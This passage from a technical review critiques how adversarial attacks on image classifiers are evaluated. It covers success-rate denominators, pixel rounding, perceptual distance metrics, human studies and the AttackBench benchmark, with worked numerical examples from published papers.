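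Rounding can also push a change over the limit. The usual MNIST limit of 0.3 equals 76.5 levels on the 0–255 pixel scale. If an attack raises a background pixel from 0 to 76.5 and the software rounds it to 77, the change becomes 0.302. A tester should therefore round before checking the limit, which means a pixel can change by at most 76 levels.

The attacker would not need to round pixel values if they could feed fractional values directly into the network. Kurakin and colleagues include this case in their definition of a digital attack, but their practical example is an attacker who uploads a PNG file, which stores pixel values as whole numbers.

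### Which attempts belong in the denominator

For ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner attacked only images that the network had classified correctly, because a best-case attack on a misclassified image would succeed without changing it. They didn't apply this condition to MNIST or CIFAR-10.

In experiments with blank images, the MNIST network classified an all-black image as a 1 and an all-white image as an 8. An attack that starts from the black image and targets a 1 therefore succeeds without changing any pixels.

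An invented example shows how much the choice of images can matter. A network classifies the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, 1,000 of which are frogs, with 92% accuracy in every class. The target class is always "frog". The network correctly classifies 920 frogs and 8,280 other images. It misclassifies 720 non-frogs, 80 of them as frogs.

The success rate has three plausible denominators: all 10,000 images, the 9,000 non-frogs, and the 8,280 non-frogs that the network originally classified correctly. The middle columns of the table give the number of images labelled "frog" after each attack.

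| Attack | Frogs (1,000) | Misclassified non-frogs (720) | Correctly classified non-frogs (8,280) | Rate over all images | Rate over non-frogs | Rate over correctly classified non-frogs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Changes nothing | 920 | 80 | 0 | 10.0% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Weak | 940 | 103 | 207 | 12.5% | 3.4% | 2.5% |
| Moderate | 990 | 520 | 4,140 | 56.5% | 51.8% | 50.0% |
| Strong | 1,000 | 720 | 8,197 | 99.2% | 99.1% | 99.0% |

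When the target class is frog, an attack that does nothing has a 10% success rate over all CIFAR-10 images, mainly because the network already classifies most frog images as frogs. Excluding frog images removes most of this false success, and excluding the other images that the network misclassifies removes the rest.

The choice of denominator hardly affects the strong attack's success rate, but it makes the weak attack look five times as successful. It therefore matters most on defended networks, where true success rates are low. If nearly every attempt on an undefended network succeeds, a paper can omit the denominator without misleading readers much.

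The denominator doesn't explain every large gap between success rates, though. Su and colleagues tested their one-pixel attack twice on similar networks. With correctly classified images from the standard CIFAR-10 test set, the attack reached a given target in 3.56% of attempts on an all-convolutional network. With all kinds of images from Kaggle's version of the test set, the rate was 19.82%.

The network misclassified 13.06% of the Kaggle images. A misclassified image could already be in at most one of its nine target classes, so these errors could add at most about 1.5 percentage points to the success rate. The rest of the gap must have other causes. Su and colleagues suggest one is that many of the Kaggle images were blurred, rotated or otherwise degraded, and the network classified them less confidently. They also allowed the search up to about 40,000 evaluations per attempt on the Kaggle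 images, compared with 15,000 on the standard ones.

### Success rates near 10% on defended networks

Some researchers use all ten labels as targets for each image, including the true one. An attack that does nothing then has a success rate of exactly 10%, whatever the network's accuracy, because the network's prediction always matches one of the ten targets. If the target is instead chosen at random from the ten labels, the success rate is 10% on average.

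Han and colleagues attacked ResNet-32 using an iterative gradient method with random target labels, and reported both the attack's success rate and the network's accuracy on the altered images. On the undefended network, the success rate was 99.40% and the accuracy was 9.54%. These add up to 108.94%. If both figures describe the same images, at least 8.94% of the attempts therefore counted as both a success and a correct classification, which can happen only when the target label is the true one.

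The overlap matters more on defended networks. After adversarial training with images from one of their generators, the same attack succeeded 12.34% of the time, and the network's accuracy was 89.24%. If the target was the true class in a tenth of the attacks, and the network chose that class in 90% to 100% of those cases, they account for 9 to 10 of the 12.34 percentage points. The success rate for wrong classes would then be only about 3% or 4%.

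AI-GAN's success rates on defended CIFAR-10 networks are all around 10%, possibly for the same reason. Bai and colleagues draw target classes at random during training and don't state whether their test excludes the true class. If it doesn't, a rate of 10% means the attack achieved nothing. Ordinary mistakes are a less likely explanation, because a defended network with 80% accuracy would put only about 2% of unaltered images in a given wrong class if its errors were spread evenly.

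This is an inference, however, and some evidence is against it. The same comparison includes rates of 0.02% and 0.00% for Carlini and Wagner's attack on defended CIFAR-10 networks. An attack could hardly score so low if a tenth of its targets were the true class. Several of the MNIST rates also match those in the AdvGAN paper by Xiao and colleagues, where some attacks score as low as 1.6%. The comparison may therefore combine rates with different denominators. Alternatively, AI-GAN may really have reached a wrong target class about 10% of the time.

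Another version of the *AI-GAN* paper adds to the uncertainty. It tests ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, and reports success rates of 17.7% to 45.5% for AI-GAN on the defended CIFAR-10 networks. Including attacks that target an image's true class could inflate these rates but can't fully explain them. If such attacks made up a tenth of the total and all succeeded, the success rates for attacks that target a wrong class would still be about 9% to 39%.

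### Distances averaged over successes only

Because a mean distance usually leaves out failed attempts, it can make a worse attack look better. For example, one attack might reach the target class on five images at distances of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, an average of 4. Another might reach it on the first two images at 1.5 and 2.5 and fail on the other three, for an average of 2. The first attack's average is twice as large even though it did better on every image.

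Mean distance alone can make a less successful attack look better, as in Carlini and Wagner's comparison of loss functions, described earlier. For the hardest MNIST targets, the loss based on probabilities had a mean distance of 2.93 with 18% success, while the loss based on logits had a mean distance of 6.03 with 100% success.

The figures don't establish that the probability loss did better on the images where it succeeded. The logit loss could plausibly also have averaged 2.93 on that 18%, since an average of only 6.7 on the rest would give its overall mean of 6.03.

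The effect is even larger when the loss stays the same and only the method of keeping pixel values valid changes.

| Loss and method | Success rate, hardest target | Mean distance of successes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probabilities, tanh | 18% | 2.93 |
| Probabilities, clipping inside the loss | 40% | 10.22 |
| Probabilities, clipping after each step | 53% | 18.90 |
| Logits, tanh | 100% | 6.03 |

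Clipping after each step nearly tripled the success rate of the probability loss, but the mean distance became more than six times as large. The extra successes were probably on harder images, which needed larger changes. The method may also have made needlessly large changes to the easier images, and the mean alone doesn't show how much each cause contributed.

One remedy is to compare two attacks only on the images where both succeeded, though this ignores the images where only one did. Another is to treat each failure as an infinite distance and report the median. In the invented example, the medians are 3 and infinity, which ranks the attacks correctly. Reporting the success rate at several distance limits is even more informative. At a limit of 3, for instance, the first attack succeeds on 60% of the images and the second on 40%.

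### A recommended definition

The following definition combines the conditions above for an attack with a stated distance measure d and limit ε. An attempt consists of an image x and a target class t. It counts only if the network assigns x to its true class y and t differs from y. The attacker returns an image, and the tester rounds its pixel values to whole numbers from 0 to 255 to get x′, then runs x′ through the network again.

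success rate = (attempts with C(x′) = t and d(x, x′) ≤ ε) / (all attempts that count)

For a minimum-distortion attack, the tester can calculate this rate at several values of ε. Each part of the definition has a reason:

- The network must classify the original correctly, so that its existing mistakes don't count as successes. On an inaccurate network this excludes many images, so a paper should also report the clean accuracy.
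- The target must differ from the true class, because otherwise an attack that does nothing can score 10%. Together with the condition on the original, this also ensures that the image isn't already in the target class. The 2026 study of image size keeps misclassified images for the other targets, which is defensible if the paper says so.
- The network must output the target class itself, because any other wrong label shows that the attacker disrupted the network without controlling its answer.
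- The change must stay within ε, because an attacker with no limit could simply submit a picture of the target class. Whether a person still sees the original class is a separate question.
- Rounding comes before both checks because the saved image is what an attacker can actually submit, and rounding can change both its label and its distance from the original.
- Failed attempts stay in the denominator, even if the attack crashed or ran out of time. In the 2017 contest, Kurakin and colleagues gave such attempts zero points. Otherwise an attack could raise its success rate by giving up on difficult images.
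- There is no minimum probability, because its strictness depends on the scale of the network's logits. A researcher who needs confident wrong answers can add one, but should also report the success rate without it.

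## Judging whether the altered image still looks like the original

Without a limit on the change, an attacker could submit a real image of the target class, and the network would classify it correctly. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) states the assumption behind such limits: a small enough change does not alter the image's true class, so a network that changes its answer has made a mistake. Whether this assumption holds depends on what people see in the altered image.

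"Looks like the original" can mean several things. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, distinguish three that matter here:

- Indistinguishable: nobody can detect the change, even next to the original.
- Content-preserving: the change may be obvious, but the image clearly shows the same thing as before.
- Non-suspicious: the image passes for a real one when there is no original to compare it with.

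A targeted attack has to preserve at least the content of the image, because otherwise the network's new answer may be correct. A 3 with a grey smudge in the corner still shows a 3, although anyone can tell it from the original. Submitting a neat 5 in its place would be non-suspicious but would not preserve the content.

### Distances in grey levels

An L2 distance is easier to picture as a typical change per pixel value. For an image with n values, the root-mean-square change on the 0-to-255 scale is 255 × L2/√n. For random targets on MNIST, Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack needed an average distance of 1.76, which corresponds to a change of 255 × 1.76/28, or 16 grey levels. On CIFAR-10 the change is only about 1.5 levels.

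| Dataset | Distance or limit | Change in grey levels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | L2 of 1.76 (random target) | 16.0, root mean square |
| MNIST | L2 of 2.60 (hardest target) | 23.7, root mean square |
| MNIST | L-infinity limit of 0.3 | Up to 76.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 of 0.33 (random target) | 1.5, root mean square |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 of 0.51 (hardest target) | 2.3, root mean square |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity limit of 8/255 | Up to 8 |

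The usual L-infinity limit on MNIST is 0.3, almost ten times the usual limit on CIFAR-10. MNIST images can be changed more because their digits are nearly black and white. Even if every background pixel rises from 0 to 0.3 and every ink pixel falls from 1 to 0.7, the digit still stands out. But 0.3 may not be safe, because *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) gives about 0.1 as a limit that prevents changes of class on such images.

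These averages assume that the attack spreads the change evenly. If it puts the whole 1.76 into 50 pixels of a digit, each changes by about 63 levels.

Two images can also look similar despite a large distance between them. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, describe two 32-by-32 photographs, a dog and a horse, that other researchers had slightly rotated and shifted. Both look much the same as before, but at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values in each changed, and the L2 distance was at least 15.83. That distance corresponds to a root-mean-square change of 73 levels, about 48 times what Carlini and Wagner's attack needed.

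People also notice changes more easily in smooth areas of an image than in busy ones, so Luo, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Imperceptible and Robust Adversarial Example Attacks against Neural Networks*, divide each pixel's change by the standard deviation of the 3×3 square around it and add up the results. A change to a plain wall therefore adds more to the total than the same change to a cluttered desk. In the blank background of an MNIST digit, the standard deviation is 0 and the formula is undefined. A working version has to add a constant or leave those pixels alone, and either choice affects the result.

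### SSIM, LPIPS and FID

Structural similarity (SSIM) compares two images window by window. In Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, the windows are 7 pixels wide and the score is a product of three factors:

SSIM = (2μμ′ + C₁)/(μ² + μ′² + C₁) × (2σσ′ + C₂)/(σ² + σ′² + C₂) × (s + C₃)/(σσ′ + C₃)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the original window, μ′ and σ′ are those of the altered one, and s is the covariance between the two. The factors compare brightness, contrast and pattern. The small constants C₁, C₂ and C₃ prevent division by zero. Identical images score 1, and the lowest possible score is −1.

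On MNIST, the blank background can dominate the SSIM score. Suppose noise raises a window's mean by 0.1 and adds an unrelated pattern with a standard deviation of 0.1. With common constants (C₁ = 0.0001, C₂ = 0.0009 and C₃ half of C₂), a textured window with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3 scores 0.93, while a blank window with the same noise scores less than 0.001. So faint noise around a legible digit can produce a very low average. Window size is also a problem. Seven pixels span a quarter of the width of an MNIST image but only about 2% of the width of a 299-pixel photograph, so "local" structure covers a different share of each image.

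Sharif and colleagues found that SSIM can mislead in both directions. The slightly rotated and shifted horse scored only 0.36 against its original. When they replaced the face in a portrait of an actress with an actor's, the result scored 0.95. The original portrait with uniform noise added scored 0.87, so by SSIM it was less similar to the original than the picture with a different person's face.

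Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) compares the features that a network such as AlexNet, trained to classify ImageNet photographs, computes from the two images at several layers. It scales the features at each position to unit length, then adds up their weighted squared differences, averaged over positions. The weights are learned from people's judgements of which of two distorted patches looked closer to an original. A higher LPIPS means a greater difference.

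*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) found a correlation of 0.94 between AlexNet-based LPIPS and how easily people noticed adversarial changes. Even an untrained network did better than L2. Sen and colleagues, however, got poor results from another network-based distance, which used only the last hidden layer of Inception v3. When people could just notice a change to a photograph of a macaw, the median distance was 1.8 for scattered red dots and 13.6 for an adversarial change. The two findings are compatible because Sen's group made the adversarial change by attacking Inception v3 itself, so it was designed to have a large effect on that network's features. A paper that reports LPIPS should compute it with a different network from the one under attack.

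These networks are poorly suited to small images. AlexNet's first filters cover 11×11 pixels and move four pixels at a time. In the common PyTorch version, a CIFAR-10 image shrinks to 7×7 positions after the first layer and to a single position by the third. An MNIST image is too small to reach the third layer. Researchers can enlarge the images first, but the enlarged images are blurrier than the photographs that the network was trained on and that people judged.

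Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares two collections of images instead of an image with its original. It computes 2,048 Inception features for every image, then compares the features' means μ and covariance matrices Σ in the two collections:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, means of 5 and 6 and standard deviations of 2 and 3 give (5 − 6)² + (2 − 3)² = 2.

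FID measures whether images look realistic as a group, not whether each one still resembles its original. If an attacker replaced every test image with a real image of its target class, and the targets were evenly spread across classes, the FID would be close to zero, which is an excellent score, even though distance limits exist to prevent this kind of cheating. The Inception network used to compute FID also takes 299×299-pixel images, so software enlarges MNIST and CIFAR-10 images about tenfold in each direction. Attack papers commonly use 1,000 altered images, which are too few to estimate the covariance of Inception's 2,048 features well.

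### Judging from printed examples

Many papers support their claims about appearance with a figure. Carlini and Wagner describe almost all the digits in the figure for their L2 attack as indistinguishable from the originals, and single out a 7 turned into a 6 as the exception. The same pair was the worst for their L-infinity attack, and the changes from their L0 attack were generally noticeable. They could see no difference in the CIFAR-10 images from their L2 and L-infinity attacks, which fits the grey-level figures above.

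Carlini and Wagner used the first test image of each class, which prevents researchers from picking flattering examples. But this leaves only ten originals per dataset, and the researchers themselves judge whether the altered images look the same. Xiao and colleagues chose their CIFAR-10 examples of stAdv, a deformation attack, at random from the successful ones. Luo and colleagues print altered versions of eight images, four from each dataset, and conclude that their own attack is the least perceptible.

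Zhou and colleagues present lower L0 and L2 distances as evidence of "visual imperceptibility". In their targeted MNIST test, the median L2 distance fell from 1.75 with Sign-OPT to 1.66 with their method. This lowers the root-mean-square change per pixel from 15.9 grey levels to 15.1, a difference that probably no one could see.

### Experiments with people

The best-known human study of an attack on ResNet-32 used ImageNet-type photographs rather than CIFAR-10 images. Xiao and colleagues altered 600 of these photographs, each 299 pixels wide, with stAdv. Participants saw an original and its altered version side by side for two seconds, then chose the more realistic one with no time limit. In 2,740 answers from 93 people, they chose the altered image 47.01% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if they couldn't tell the two apart.

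With that many answers, chance alone would typically move the rate by about one point, so people probably did slightly better than guessing. We would expect this result if they spotted the altered image in 6% of trials and guessed in the rest. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) used a similar procedure for two attacks that change colours and textures, and people chose the altered images in 47.6% and 43.3% of trials.

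The 47.01% result doesn't apply to MNIST or CIFAR-10, for which Xiao's group relied on figures in the paper. Moving an edge by one pixel shifts it by 1/299 of the width of a 299-pixel-wide photograph, but by 1/32 of the width of a CIFAR-10 image. The question was also about realism, and a realistic image can still show something different from the original.

Sen's group tested whether people could detect a change by having them strengthen one, step by step, in one of three 299-pixel photographs until they could just see it. The analysis covers the 42 people, out of 68, who passed attention checks. Two of the changes altered 288 red values of a cat photograph by equal amounts, so the L0, L2 and L-infinity distances were the same for both. People needed a median change of 62 levels to notice scattered dots but only 37 when the altered pixels were around the cat's eyes, a difference that no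 pixel distance of this type can account for.

On a photograph of a panda, people noticed a 6-level change to a square 101 pixels wide, which is below the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8 levels. On the macaw, they noticed an adversarial change at a median L2 distance of 1,049 on the 0-to-255 scale, or about 2 levels root mean square. Carlini and Wagner's CIFAR-10 changes average 1.5 levels by the same measure. The photographs were large and people could switch back to the original, so these thresholds are only a rough guide for small images. Still, they don't support treating every change below 8/255 as invisible.

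Sharif and colleagues used MNIST and CIFAR-10. They asked 399 people to choose one of ten labels for each of 25 images. Each participant saw only unaltered images, images altered to fool a network, or images altered to fool both the network and people. To make the last kind of image, a team member edited MNIST digits by hand, and a program searched for changes to CIFAR-10 images that gave them low structural similarity (SSIM) to the originals.

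| Dataset and size of change | Correct on unaltered images | Correct on images made to fool a network | Correct on images made to fool people too |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, L0 of 4–5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

On MNIST, changing about 35 pixels by hand made the digits almost impossible to read correctly, while an attack that changed slightly more pixels did not measurably reduce legibility. The number of changed pixels is a poor guide to whether a digit stays legible, because a few pixels in the right place can complete a stroke.

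The CIFAR-10 changes were much larger than usual. An L2 distance of 6, a root-mean-square change of about 28 grey levels, is 18 times the 0.33 that Carlini and Wagner needed. An L-infinity distance of 0.1 is more than three times the usual limit of 8/255. The results therefore don't show that a change within that limit can make people see another class.

A smaller study, *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019), asked 20 students and researchers to pick the five altered images closest to an original, using images from CIFAR-10 and of road signs. Participants largely agreed with one another, but their ranking differed from the one based on L1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes.

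### When the new label is right

Suppose a targeted attack is meant to make the network classify a 3 as a 5, but it turns the digit into an actual 5. The network then correctly classifies the altered image as a 5, but the usual success test still counts the attack as successful.

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) showed that the common MNIST limits permit such changes. For each of 100 test digits, the researchers' program searched for the closest training image of a different digit, after small rotations and shifts that don't affect the class. It then moved the original towards that image as far as the limit allowed. In the L0 version, it divided the difference between the two images into clusters of pixels and tried applying only some of them. They also altered 50 digits by hand.

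Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. The researchers counted a digit as changed if at least 70% of the people who labelled it agreed on a new label.

| Change to the digit | Share of images with a new label |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0% |
| L0, by program | 55% |
| L-infinity of 0.3, by program | 21% |
| L-infinity of 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| L-infinity of 0.4, by program | 37% |
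| L-infinity of 0.4, by hand | 88% |

(For the L0 images, the paper also reports 34 that kept their label and 18 without agreement. Together with the 55, that makes 107 out of 100, so at least one count is wrong.)

The L0 images whose label changed had 25.9 changed pixels on average. Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack changed 16 pixels for a random target and 33 for the hardest target. An L0 limit that allows the hardest attacks therefore also lets someone redraw many of the digits.

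Tramèr and colleagues built these images to expose the opposite mistake, which they call excessive invariance, in which a network keeps its old label after the digit has changed. An undefended network gave the new, correct label to 80% of the changed L0 images. If that label were the target, the usual test would count each of these correct answers as a successful attack.

Defended networks did worse. One trained on changes of up to 0.3 never gave the new label to digits changed within that limit. Another was mathematically proven to keep at least 87% accuracy on the test set under any change of up to 0.4. It gave the original label to 96% of the 100 images altered by program at that limit, but agreed with people on only 63% of them (the paper's introduction gives 60%) and on 12% of the hand-made images. The proof is sound, but it counts the original label as correct even when people read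 a different digit.

Ordinary attacks on undefended networks probably don't make many digits look like other digits. People read 97% of Sharif's attacked digits correctly. When Carlini and Wagner's attacks started from an all-black image, none of the resulting "digits" was recognisable, although an earlier, less efficient L0 attack had produced recognisable 0s, 2s, 3s and 5s from the same starting image.

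Altered images are more likely to resemble the target class when the network is defended, because defended networks resist many of the small changes that fool ordinary ones. Tramèr's group cites work by Tsipras and colleagues, who used a defended network to turn CIFAR-10 images gradually into other classes with changes of up to 32/255, four times the usual limit. When a paper reports a low success rate on a defended MNIST network with a limit of 0.3, some of the successes may be images that people would also assign to the target class.

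### Distances as stand-ins for perception

A common answer to such findings is that nobody meant distance limits to model human vision. The limits were intended as a toy problem in the work that made them popular, according to Gilmer and colleagues, who include Ian Goodfellow, but many later papers treated them as more than that. Carlini and Wagner decline to say which distance is best, but they cite earlier work that calls these distances reasonable approximations of perceived difference. Sen's group surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used pixel distances in attacks. Of these 27, about a fifth assumed without evidence that the distances match perception, and half used them because other papers did.

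Gilmer and colleagues object mainly to claims about security. They looked for a real system where an attacker would need to make an indistinguishable change and found no compelling case. Someone streaming a pirated boxing match, for instance, can visibly crop the picture because viewers want the stream and don't mind the cropping. If attackers have this much freedom, resistance to tiny changes is weak evidence of safety.

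Carlini and colleagues, again including Goodfellow, accept that distance limits match real threats poorly, but defend them as precise enough to test. They argue that a network that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against an attacker with more freedom, although one that resists them may still fail against a realistic attacker. *RobustBench* (2020) likewise calls resistance to small changes necessary but not sufficient.

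This defence works when every image within the limit keeps its true class. It doesn't work for MNIST at 0.3 or 0.4, where some of the allowed images show a different digit and a good classifier should change its answer. It is stronger for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, because the CIFAR-10 examples whose true class changed used alterations at least three times as large.

A better distance would help, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that a perfect one is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. They call a distance aligned with human labels if every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of a different class. With such a distance and at least one labelled example of each class, anyone could classify a new image without error by finding the nearest example.

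Researchers have therefore kept the old distances. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) still uses L0, L1, L2 and L-infinity, but recommends a curve showing how accuracy falls as the allowed distance grows, so that the result doesn't depend on a single limit. Sharif and colleagues recommend testing with people as well. This is quick and cheap on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where their participants took about six minutes each and received one dollar.

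## Comparing results across papers

A success rate near 100% on an undefended network is a poor basis for ranking attacks, because the usual limits on perturbation size are larger than a good attack needs. Even for the hardest target class of each image, Carlini and Wagner's L-infinity attack had an average L-infinity perturbation of 0.23 on MNIST and 0.019 on CIFAR-10, compared with the usual limits of 0.3 and 0.031.

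An average below the limit doesn't mean that every attempt stays below it. With an average of 0.019, as many as 61% of the attempts could exceed 0.031 if the others needed almost no change. Direct tests make this unlikely, at least for random targets. Although their attack had to estimate gradients from queries, Bhagoji and colleagues reached a random target class on a ResNet-32 for all 1,000 of their CIFAR-10 images while staying within 8/255 (about 0.031).

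Small gaps between success rates near 100% can also be due to chance. On 1,000 images, a rate of 99.9% means one failure and a rate of 99.5% means five. An attack with no failures in 1,000 attempts could still have a true failure rate of 0.3%.

### Ways to separate strong attacks

A stricter limit spreads the attacks out again. Zhang and colleagues chose four limits at which they expected MarginAttack to succeed on roughly 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of images. These are their untargeted L-infinity results on a ResNet-32, with limits on the 0-to-255 scale:

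| Limit | Fast gradient sign | PGD | MarginAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 18.5% | 18.9% | 21.1% |
| 0.4 | 31.0% | 38.9% | 42.2% |
| 0.6 | 41.1% | 59.1% | 62.6% |
| 1 | 54.7% | 84.1% | 87.3% |

At the usual limit of 8, the gap between PGD and MarginAttack would probably disappear. Limits as small as those in the table are useful for comparing algorithms but not for testing practical attacks. Saving an image with whole-number pixel values rounds away any change of less than half a grey level, so no change in the first two rows would survive in an ordinary image file.

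Attacks with the same success rate can also differ in distance, number of queries and how they perform on hard targets. Hard targets are most useful for identifying attacks that stop too early. For example, in tests by Rony and colleagues, the 100-step version of Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack reached the hardest MNIST target for less than a third of the images.

Running time is harder to compare because it depends on the code and the machine. Carlini and Wagner declined to publish exact times. They had written their L2 attack, but not their other two attacks, to process hundreds of images at once, which made it 10 to 100 times faster. Bai and colleagues list the same times for the fast gradient sign method and Carlini and Wagner's attack as the AdvGAN paper by Xiao and colleagues, and add a time of 0.7 seconds for PGD. If they copied the first two times, their table mixes times from different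 machines.

### AttackBench

New attacks usually beat older ones in the papers that introduce them, but each paper uses its own networks, code and number of steps. Cinà and colleagues built AttackBench to test attacks under the same conditions. They posted a preprint in 2024, and the paper was published in the AAAI conference proceedings in April 2025.

The benchmark covers 20 attacks in 102 implementations. These come from six public libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, AdvLib, ART, TorchAttacks and DeepRobust) and from the attacks' original code. The networks are five CIFAR-10 classifiers, tested on all 10,000 test images, and four ImageNet classifiers, tested on 5,000 images. There are no MNIST networks and no ResNet-32. (The described runs add up to 510 on CIFAR-10 and 140 on ImageNet, or 650, but both the paper and the AttackBench project page give a total of 815.)

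AttackBench runs every attack in its untargeted form, so it doesn't measure targeted success. The one partial exception is targeted Auto-PGD, which aims at several classes in turn, but the benchmark keeps its best result as an untargeted one. The ranking is therefore evidence of how well an attack finds small changes, and only indirect evidence of how well it reaches one class chosen beforehand.

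#### The budget

The benchmark allows each attack at most 2,000 passes through the network per image. A simple attack uses two passes per step, a forward pass to compute the logits and a backward pass to compute the gradient, so it gets 1,000 steps. Once an attack has used all its passes, the benchmark returns the correct label and a gradient of zero, so the attack can finish without crashing but can't improve. The benchmark also records the best altered image found during the run, because many implementations return the last one even if an earlier one was better.

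Fixed-limit attacks need an extra search for the smallest limit that works. The benchmark doubles the limit after a failure or halves it after a success until it has both a limit that fails and one that works, then narrows the range between them. It allows ten steps for this search and divides the 2,000 passes among them.

This budget is far too small for the usual version of Carlini and Wagner's attack, so Cinà's group used a shortened version. The attack's position in the ranking applies to that version, and the full attack may get better results.

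#### The score

The benchmark's main score, local optimality, compares an attack with the best result that any tested attack achieved on each image. It uses a curve of robust accuracy against the limit on the change:

local optimality = (ρ · ε₀ − A) / (ρ · ε₀ − A*)

Here ρ is the clean accuracy, A is the area under the attack's curve, and A* is the area under the curve for the best results combined. Both areas are measured from 0 to ε₀, the smallest limit at which the combined results fool the network on every image. An attack that matches the best result everywhere scores 100%, and one that finds no adversarial examples within ε₀ scores 0%. Global optimality is the average over several networks.

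Suppose a network classifies four images correctly, and the best results for them are distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Then ε₀ is 4. Each area is the average distance, with distances above ε₀ counted as ε₀, so A* is 2.5. An attack that needs distances of 1, 3, 4 and 6 succeeds on every image, but its area is (1 + 3 + 4 + 4)/4 = 3 and its score is (4 − 3)/(4 − 2.5) ≈ 67%.

The score counts failures as well as distances, so failing on hard images doesn't improve an attack's score. But the score is sensitive to a single unusual image. If the best result on the fourth image were 40 instead of 4, and the attack's result were 60, its score would rise to 98% even with no improvement on the other three. Two attacks can therefore both score near 100% even though their distances differ substantially on most images.

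Attacks with nearly equal success rates can differ widely in local optimality. On the undefended CIFAR-10 network, 23 of the 33 L-infinity implementations had a 100% success rate with no limit on the size of the change, but their local optimality ranged from 42.3% to 99.5%. Even the single-step gradient sign method succeeded on 99.8% of images, with an optimality of 56.2%.

#### The same attack in different code

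Two implementations of the same attack can differ more than two different attacks do. The table gives global optimality for Auto-PGD, while for Carlini and Wagner's attack it gives local optimality on one adversarially trained network.

| Attack and test | Better version | Worse version | Difference in the code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Auto-PGD, L1, CIFAR-10 | 90.9% (original) | 25.6% (ART) | Five random starts instead of one |
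| Auto-PGD, L2, ImageNet | 95.9% (AdvLib) | 36.2% (original) | Different loss |
| Auto-PGD, L-infinity, ImageNet | 97.0% (AdvLib) | 39.1% (original) | Different loss |
| Carlini and Wagner's, L2, CIFAR-10 | 94.4% (AdvLib) | 68.8% (ART) | Two backward passes per step instead of one |

The extra random starts hurt only because the number of passes is fixed, so they leave fewer for finding a smaller limit. With unlimited passes, more starts could only help. The original Auto-PGD code is the better version in the first row and the worse version in the next two, so a reader who knows only that a paper used the original code still can't tell whether it used the better version.

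In the main L-infinity runs, which processed CIFAR-10 images in batches of 128, TorchAttacks' version of Auto-PGD made one forward pass and no backward passes. It was still counted as successful on 5.2% of the images for the undefended network, presumably those that the network already misclassified. When Cinà and colleagues ran it on one image at a time, it matched the original code, which had the highest score of all. The batch result alone would suggest that the network was almost impossible to fool.

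The published tables give this idle version a local optimality of 66%, although the formula gives 0 to an attack that finds nothing. Either the pass counter missed some of its passes or the score is wrong. The scores of other implementations with low success rates are doubtful for the same reason. The top-ranked attacks are not affected because they succeeded on nearly every image.

### Three success rates side by side

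For targeted L-infinity attacks on undefended CIFAR-10 networks, Carlini and Wagner report a success rate of 100%, Xiao's group reports 94.7% for AdvGAN, and Bai's group reports 95.39% for AI-GAN. (The 94.7% is from the AdvGAN paper itself, because *AI-GAN* probably prints AdvGAN's two CIFAR-10 rates in the wrong columns.) By success rate alone, Carlini and Wagner's attack ranks first and AI-GAN ranks slightly above AdvGAN. The table lists the conditions behind each figure.

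| | Carlini and Wagner | Xiao and colleagues (AdvGAN) | Bai and colleagues (AI-GAN) | Can a reader correct for it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network | Design from the defensive distillation work, four convolutional layers | ResNet-32 | ResNet-32 | No |
| Clean accuracy | 80% | 92.4% | Not stated | Partly |
| Images | First 1,000 test images | Not stated | Not stated | No |
| Target class | Random, easiest and hardest wrong class | Not stated | Each of the ten classes | Partly |
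| Limit | None; average change of 0.013 for a random target | 8/255 | 8/255 | Yes, with the distance for each image |
| Denominator | All 1,000 images, including misclassified ones | Not stated | Not stated | Within bounds |
| Compute | Up to a few minutes per image | Under 0.01 seconds per 1,000 images, after training | Under 0.01 seconds, after training | Partly |

The missing distance limit is the easiest difference to correct. Carlini and Wagner published their code, so anyone can rerun the attack, record the distance for each image and count how many fall within 8/255. The rerun is necessary because the published average distance can't be converted into a success rate.

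The effect of misclassified images can also be corrected for. About 20% of Carlini and Wagner's CIFAR-10 images are misclassified, and these need no change in the best case. The best-case average of 0.0092 therefore corresponds to about 0.0092/0.8 = 0.0115 for the correctly classified images. The correction is much smaller for a random target.

*AI-GAN* doesn't report how many attempts it made, but each of its success rates for individual target classes on CIFAR-10 probably covers 2,560 attempts, or 20 batches of 128. All twenty rates equal a whole number of successes out of 2,560, to the printed precision. For example, 95.90% is 2,455 out of 2,560. Only about a quarter of two-decimal percentages have this property, so a coincidence is extremely unlikely.

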